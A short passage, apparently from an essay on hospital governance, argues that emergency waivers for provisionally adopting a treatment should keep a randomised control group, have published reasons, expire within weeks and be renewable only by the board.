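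An emergency waiver should therefore let a provisional adoption start sooner, but the hospital should still keep a randomly chosen group on the best alternative. The senior doctor who grants the waiver should publish the reasons for it, as federal agencies must. But a year between reviews is too long for an emergency measure, so the waiver should expire after a few weeks. Only the board should be able to renew it, because an emergency that lasts for months leaves time for a trial.
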